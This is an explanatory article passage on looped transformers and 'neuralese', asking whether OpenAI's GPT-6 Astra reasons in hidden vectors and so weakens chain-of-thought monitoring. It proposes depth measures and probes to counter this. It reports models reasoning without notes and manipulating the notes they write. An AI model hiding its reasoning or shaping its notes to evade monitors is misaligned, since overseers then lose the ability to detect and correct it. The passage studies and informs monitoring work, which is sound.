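Two days before Astra's release, The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that the model used recurrent depth, the kind of looping that Geiping and colleagues had tested. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Others told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about rival companies copying the technique and taking it further.

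OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny the report, but said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra would still need to write out long calculations. By comparison, looping multiplies the depth of Geiping and colleagues' model by 16.5. However, much depends on whether depth is counted for a single token or across tokens. If the vectors from the end of the loop for one token feed into early layers for the next, a hidden calculation can continue from token to token, and its length isn't limited by the depth for a single token. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether Astra has such a connection. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning but not the architecture.

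It is therefore unknown whether looping contributed to Astra's weaker monitorability. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) doubts it, arguing that better models write shorter notes because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. That could explain why the notes are shorter, but not why they contain less incriminating information. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives other reasons for the decline in monitorability, including models' growing ability to reason without notes and to manipulate the notes they write.

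Outsiders could settle part of the dispute if companies published a common measure. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes one, which estimates how much step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues' paper, which Pachocki co-authored, asked developers to report this kind of change, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

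### Reading the hidden steps instead

A second reply to Korbak and colleagues is that monitors could read the hidden vectors directly, as researchers did with the Sokoban network's plans. Geiping and colleagues found that their looped model's hidden state moved in circles over the repetitions for some tokens when a prompt called for numerical reasoning. Ouro, another looped model, can turn the result of each of its four passes into a prediction of the next token, so an observer can see the prediction change, though this doesn't explain why the model makes it. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies how hidden steps affect one another in Coconut and in CODI, a related method that trains some hidden states to match those of a model that reasons in writing. This training might make the states easier to interpret.

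Unlike a probe, however, a written plan can reveal something nobody thought to look for. Pachocki proposes combining the two by training monitors with access to both the network's internal activity and its notes. To train them, developers would need examples in which they already know what the model was hiding.
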